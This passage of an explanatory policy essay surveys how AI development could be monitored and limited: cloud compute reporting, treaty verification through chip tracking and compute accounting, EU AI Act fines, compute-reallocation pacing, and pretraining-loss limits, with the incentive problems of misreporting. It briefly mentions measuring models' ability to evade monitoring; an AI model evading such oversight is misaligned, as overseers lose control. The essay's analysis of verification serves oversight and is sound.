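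Suppose one developer divides 10^26 operations equally among four cloud companies. The four reports still add up to the correct industry total. But each cloud company sees only 2.5 × 10^25 operations, so a rule that applies to customers above 10^26 fails unless someone works out that the four accounts belong to the same developer. To work that out, the cloud companies would have to share customer information with their competitors. Egan and Heim therefore asked the government for guidance on how the companies could do so without breaking antitrust law.

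### Checking compliance with a treaty

Verifying an international agreement is harder because the party that might cheat is a government. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Under their approach, the countries would track chips through the supply chain instead of relying on discovering secret data centers, partly because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Inspectors would visit declared data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none were removed.

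The inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. In "compute accounting", the operator keeps a record of every job, and the inspectors check it, for example by re-running some jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A data center with 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 90 percent of the month's chip-hours. If the run could be spread over a year, it would take less than 1 percent of the year's chip-hours, so they would have to account for more than 99 percent. By comparison, Epoch expects most of its estimates for individual data centers to be within a factor of 1.5.

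Baker and colleagues divide the problem into checking that declared uses of compute obey the rules and that no uses go undeclared. They describe six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

Their scheme uses satellite images only as a less robust supplement. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Missing a few of those barely affects an estimate of the world's compute, but 10,000 H100s could perform 10^25 operations in about a month.

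When a company doesn't answer Epoch's questions, Epoch makes an estimate. But under a treaty, a country's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a violation, and Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume it was hiding something worse, as they can under nuclear agreements.

Much of the technology doesn't exist yet. Ansari assessed 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty, such as chips that count their own operations, were the least mature. He cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years before enough chips had the feature. He thinks the equipment should only have to reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because nobody can make equipment that a state could never tamper with. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about an early agreement, since inspectors with more physical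 access could often do without the missing technology. That would require each government to let a rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centers.

### The European Commission's new powers

The European Commission can now both monitor AI developers and enforce rules against them. The AI Act already let it ask developers of general-purpose models for technical documentation. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with an annual turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion.

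The Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has complied or if the model may pose a systemic risk. The Commission can demand access to the model for this purpose, including to its source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

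An evaluation that could lead to a fine needs different safeguards from one meant to inform the public. When CAISI announced that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, it would have made no legal difference if the true lag was five months. The European Commission must disclose its preliminary findings to a developer and let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine. The Commission would need to record exactly which version of the model it tested and how, because changing the prompt can change a score by several points.

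Ansari notes that the EU has no independent technical way to confirm that a developer reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant training run. The power to demand records should help officials more with checking reported figures than with finding undisclosed runs, because they have to suspect that a run took place before they can ask about it.

### A compute breakdown that could limit research

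In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who both worked on the AI 2027 scenario, propose that companies slow AI development by moving compute from research to other uses. Developers would publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks. A company would log each job's chip-hours, chip type, user and purpose, and convert the chip-hours into a common unit. It would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, research that makes models more capable ("capabilities" research), and other research. An outside auditor would check the result.

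The published report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, sampled in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute outside that category belonged in it, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45 percent.

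This would already be far more informative than the two percentages that Anthropic published for one week in July. But Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong motive to make their research look smaller. They think additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent despite that motive.

Whether an error of 6 percentage points is acceptable depends on the purpose. In the paper's illustration, capabilities research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20 percent with one. The error would hardly obscure such a large fall. But if the law set a limit of 20 percent, a company that reported exactly 20 percent could be using 26 percent, almost a third more than the law allowed. A regulator could allow for the error by capping the reported share at 14 percent, but then honest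 companies could not use all the compute the law allowed them.

The definitions would change too. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies redescribe their projects to avoid it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. Someone who only wanted to know how much compute goes to safety would try to avoid errors in both directions. The same company could therefore honestly report a larger share for safety under a definition meant for monitoring than under one meant for enforcement.

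### A limit based on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the models themselves. His measure, pretraining loss, describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before it practises tasks and gets feedback. The model reads a passage it has not seen and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the correct tokens probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

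loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Better predictions give a lower loss. Perplexity, which equals e^loss, expresses the same thing. OpenAI tests its models on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and at about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

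In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI's abilities come mainly from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is what to track. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's proposal for "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

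There is a good case for tracking loss. Benchmarks become useless once models score close to the maximum, but loss has held up well as a measure of progress, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Loss also reflects better algorithms, which a limit on training compute would miss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR calling loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

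The published figures were immediately useful. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. The change may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI has only a small amount of unseen code to test on.

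Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic by publishing its own loss curve. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees problems with using it as a limit. One is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, reproduces some of his figures, which compare OpenAI's models on loss and on Anthropic's private capability index:

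| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also objects that developers could change the number by adjusting the training mix or the test format. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

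Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models also divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 1.2 on a word, the one that treats it as a single token records 1.2, and the one that splits it in two records an average of 0.6. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would largely solve this, and OpenAI staff said the adjustment was easy. Monitoring may not need the adjustment, since each company's trend is informative by itself. A shared legal limit would need a common test, which some outside body would have to keep secret.

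Kaplan works for a competitor, but his figures support his main objection. Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements", so the two disagree more about how much weight to give loss than about whether to use it. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

### Whether penalties spoil information

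Kaplan's worry about manipulation is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. OpenAI had tracked its loss privately since at least 2019 and had nothing to gain from distorting it. If loss were used to enforce a limit, a slightly worse score could be worth billions to a developer. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily worsen the score with little harm to the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most alternative measures are easier to manipulate.

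The effect on information depends largely on what the penalty is for. The law that lets investors sue over a false share prospectus would punish Anthropic for misleading them about losses, but not for the losses themselves, so it improves the information they get. A limit on research compute would punish a company that truthfully reported exceeding it. This would give companies a reason to lie, which a separate penalty for lying would have to outweigh.

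That second penalty must be large enough to make honesty cheaper than lying. Suppose a company has broken a limit and faces a fine of *F* if it admits this. If it lies, it has a probability *p* of being caught and paying both *F* and an extra fine *L*. Honesty is cheaper when *p*(*F* + *L*) is greater than *F*, which means *L* must be greater than *F*(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*. If auditors catch one lie in four, the fine for lying must be more than three times the fine for breaking the limit. Better auditing reduces this ratio, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want both auditing and real liability. They also expect liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures more carefully.

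Europe's experience with training data suggests that the threat of a fine produces more reports, but not necessarily good ones. Most of the leading developers published mediocre summaries of their training data in 2026, the year the European Commission gained the power to fine them, though some would probably have published anyway.

Disclosure can be reliable even without penalties. No law made OpenAI publish its loss figures, which help its competitors, and Anthropic published its own 12 days later. The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company chooses the measure and the date, and can stop whenever the results become awkward. It can also withhold details, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

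A government could reduce selective reporting by requiring every large developer to report the same figures on the same dates, and penalising only false or missing answers. It could also keep the figures from enforcement officials, much as American law forbids the government to use people's census answers against them. Developers would then have less reason to lie. But if the figures revealed a prohibited training run, the regulator would have to discover and prove it from other evidence.
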